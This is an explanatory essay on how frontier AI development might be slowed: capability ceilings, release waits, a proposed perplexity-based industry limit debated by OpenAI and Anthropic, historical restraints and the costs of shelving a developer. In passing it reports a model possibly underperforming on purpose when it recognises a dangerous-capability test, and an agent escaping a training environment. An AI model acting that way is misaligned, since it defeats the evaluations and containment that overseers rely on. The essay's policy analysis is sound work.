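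A capability ceiling addresses the danger more directly. Some developers already name in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, and an owner could order training to stop when a model came close to having one of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one test for such an ability, in which novices act out the main steps of a biological attack in a simulation, some with a model's help and some without.

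The weakness is that nobody can test a model before training it. Testing every few days during training would reduce the risk of overshooting, but abilities sometimes appear only after further training or when somebody finds a better way to use the model. Staff who wanted to continue could also test half-heartedly, and a model might perform worse on purpose if it recognised the test.

A waiting period is the easiest limit to check, because checking it takes only a calendar. But waiting before release doesn't stop staff from using the model. 机器之心 describes three Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026 that the company had not released by early December. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model.

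Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait between finishing a new frontier model and using it internally to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). If each model takes ten weeks to build its successor, adding two weeks slows progress by a sixth. If that time falls to four weeks, the same wait slows progress by a third. A fixed wait therefore becomes more restrictive as AI research speeds up, while a fixed compute cap becomes less so. Staff could still weaken the wait by using an unfinished version of the model or by continuing other research in the meantime.

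### Perplexity as a speed limit

In late 2026 the two leading stand-alone developers began to discuss what an industry-wide limit should measure. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published OpenAI's scores on a measure called perplexity and proposed that developers adopt common limits based on it and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

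Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it has never seen. The model reads the text one token at a time and assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens, and

perplexity = *e*^loss

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were picking at random from eight options. Lower perplexity is better. Developers usually measure it after pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for doing tasks well.

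Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

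Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. The details are in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026).

Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

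Kaplan also thinks developers could cheat with almost no downside, by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as able. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks it trains models on, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another warning from Anthropic, that developers waiting at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

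OpenAI's history supports the main objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI released GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 almost three years apart with little difference in pretraining. A perplexity limit at around GPT-4's level would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress between them. Mowshowitz still thinks perplexity is useful, and quotes a METR employee who calls it much better than compute alone because so much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

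METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that pretraining began to matter more in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line to OpenAI's figures and found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the old rate, a developer would have taken 11 months to reach a limit set 0.02 below the current loss. At the new rate, it would take less than seven weeks, which leaves little time to build the safeguards it would need before passing the limit. The figures come from a small set of OpenAI's own code, so the size of the change is uncertain.

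Perplexity would suit the owner of a single developer better than it suits a whole industry. Scores from different companies are hard to compare because their models split text into tokens differently and learn from different data. The owner would only need to compare the developer's new models with its old ones on a secret text. The owner could also limit reinforcement learning separately and track the three things Kaplan would measure alongside loss: a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

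### Restraint without a purchase

Developers and governments have restrained AI and other inventions without buying anyone.

| Restraint | What it stopped | For how long | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter promise (2018) | Nothing so far | – | None so far |
| Merger talks between OpenAI and Anthropic (2023) | Nothing | – | Little |
| OpenAI's pauses (2026) | Some of its most advanced work | Briefly | Some lost ground to competitors |
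| US order (2026) | Access to two Anthropic models | 19 days | Under $3.5 billion in sales |
| Anthropic's delay (2026) | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Part of any lead |
| US secrecy orders (since 1951) | Publishing and patenting an invention | A year at a time, sometimes for decades | The inventor's income from it |

In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start assisting it, but only if that project is safety-conscious and has similar values. The typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the project will build AGI within two years. OpenAI itself decides whether a competitor is close enough and careful enough, so it can always decide that none qualifies. In its later, vaguer principles, OpenAI says it expects periods of working with other AGI efforts to solve safety problems before going further, and that its principles may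 change.

OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to combining in November 2023, when OpenAI's board, days after dismissing Altman, discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have run both companies. Ilya Sutskever, then a director, later testified that the idea lapsed after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. A single management could have slowed two leading developers without fearing that one would overtake the other, but the merger would have had to survive the revolt by OpenAI's staff.

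OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed accidents. The first came after the Hugging Face break-in. Constantin describes another in September, when OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. OpenAI said this pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it still had one of the two strongest public models in November.

The American government can act just as fast. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Anthropic would earn about $3.5 billion in 19 days at its third-quarter rate, but it must have lost much less than that because it could still sell its older models. The order gave time to check the withdrawn models by stopping customers from using them, but it didn't stop Anthropic from training new ones.

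Anthropic's delay of its next model comes closest to what a safety-minded owner would do. The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment. This could delay the next dangerous capability by six weeks, without anyone spending $2.8 trillion, if Anthropic was at least six weeks ahead, but it would cause no delay if OpenAI was level or ahead.

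Secrecy orders last longest. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency thinks publication would harm national security. More than 6,000 such orders were in force in 2024. They can be renewed every year, and inventors can claim compensation. In 1978 the government imposed orders on a cipher device and a voice scrambler, then lifted both within months after protests. An order doesn't stop others from inventing the same thing, and it wouldn't cover most frontier AI research because developers rarely seek patents on their best methods.

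The developers' latest joint promise is much weaker than any of these. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

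### What success would cost

A purchase that succeeded in slowing dangerous capabilities would also stop useful work. Safety research would suffer first, because many of the people who study the strongest models work at the leading developers, where access to those models is best. Closing Anthropic, for example, would break up one of the teams trying to work out how to align superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, said in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for doing so, according to Axios.

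Closing the leading developers would also hurt defenders. OpenAI cites Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited time in which frontier AI can help people fix weaknesses before attackers have equally strong models. The models available to attackers would keep improving, but defenders would have nothing stronger to use.

An owner could avoid some of these losses by slowing the developer down and moving its staff to safety research and defence. It could also let selected outsiders study the strongest model, although every extra person with access would make theft easier. Whether this would be better than closing the developer depends largely on how much the safety work also improves capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, began partly as a way to make AI follow people's wishes, but it also made chatbots much more useful.

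Delay also postpones benefits such as new medicines. If AI would one day save a million lives a year and a purchase postponed this by four months, about 330,000 people would die who would otherwise have lived. But if the delay also cut the chance of AI killing everyone by one in 20,000, it would save about 400,000 lives on average. Hubinger personally puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Someone who agrees will think almost any useful delay is worth the lost benefits, while someone who considers the danger imaginary will think the delay only causes deaths.

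The calculation assumes that the delay makes AI safer, but two extra months may do nothing for safety if nobody uses them well. If a competitor reaches the same capability two months after the shelved developer would have, the world also gets most of the benefits two months late. A purchase that achieves little delay therefore does little harm by postponing those benefits.

The owner's power is the hardest drawback to limit. Whoever owned a shelved model that was more capable than any other could secretly use it to break into computers, trade on financial markets or build a stronger successor. In a 2023 OpenAI post, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the public should have strong oversight of the most powerful systems, but admitted that they didn't yet know how to arrange this. A philanthropist who bought Anthropic would be making a decision for everyone without having been elected.

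One reply is that developers already have this power. Anthropic had three unreleased models by December 2026, and its owners had not bought them to restrain them. OpenAI argues that no company or small group of companies should control the economy. A charity that never ran the model would at least use this power less than a company that ran it.

The owner could also divide control of the model by encrypting its weights and splitting the key among seven people, so that any five could rebuild the key but four could learn nothing about it. Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. If three of the seven came from groups opposed to a restart, the owner could not secretly use the model or restart it from those weights without persuading at least one of them. This works only if no other copy of the weights exists, and the owner could still train a new model.
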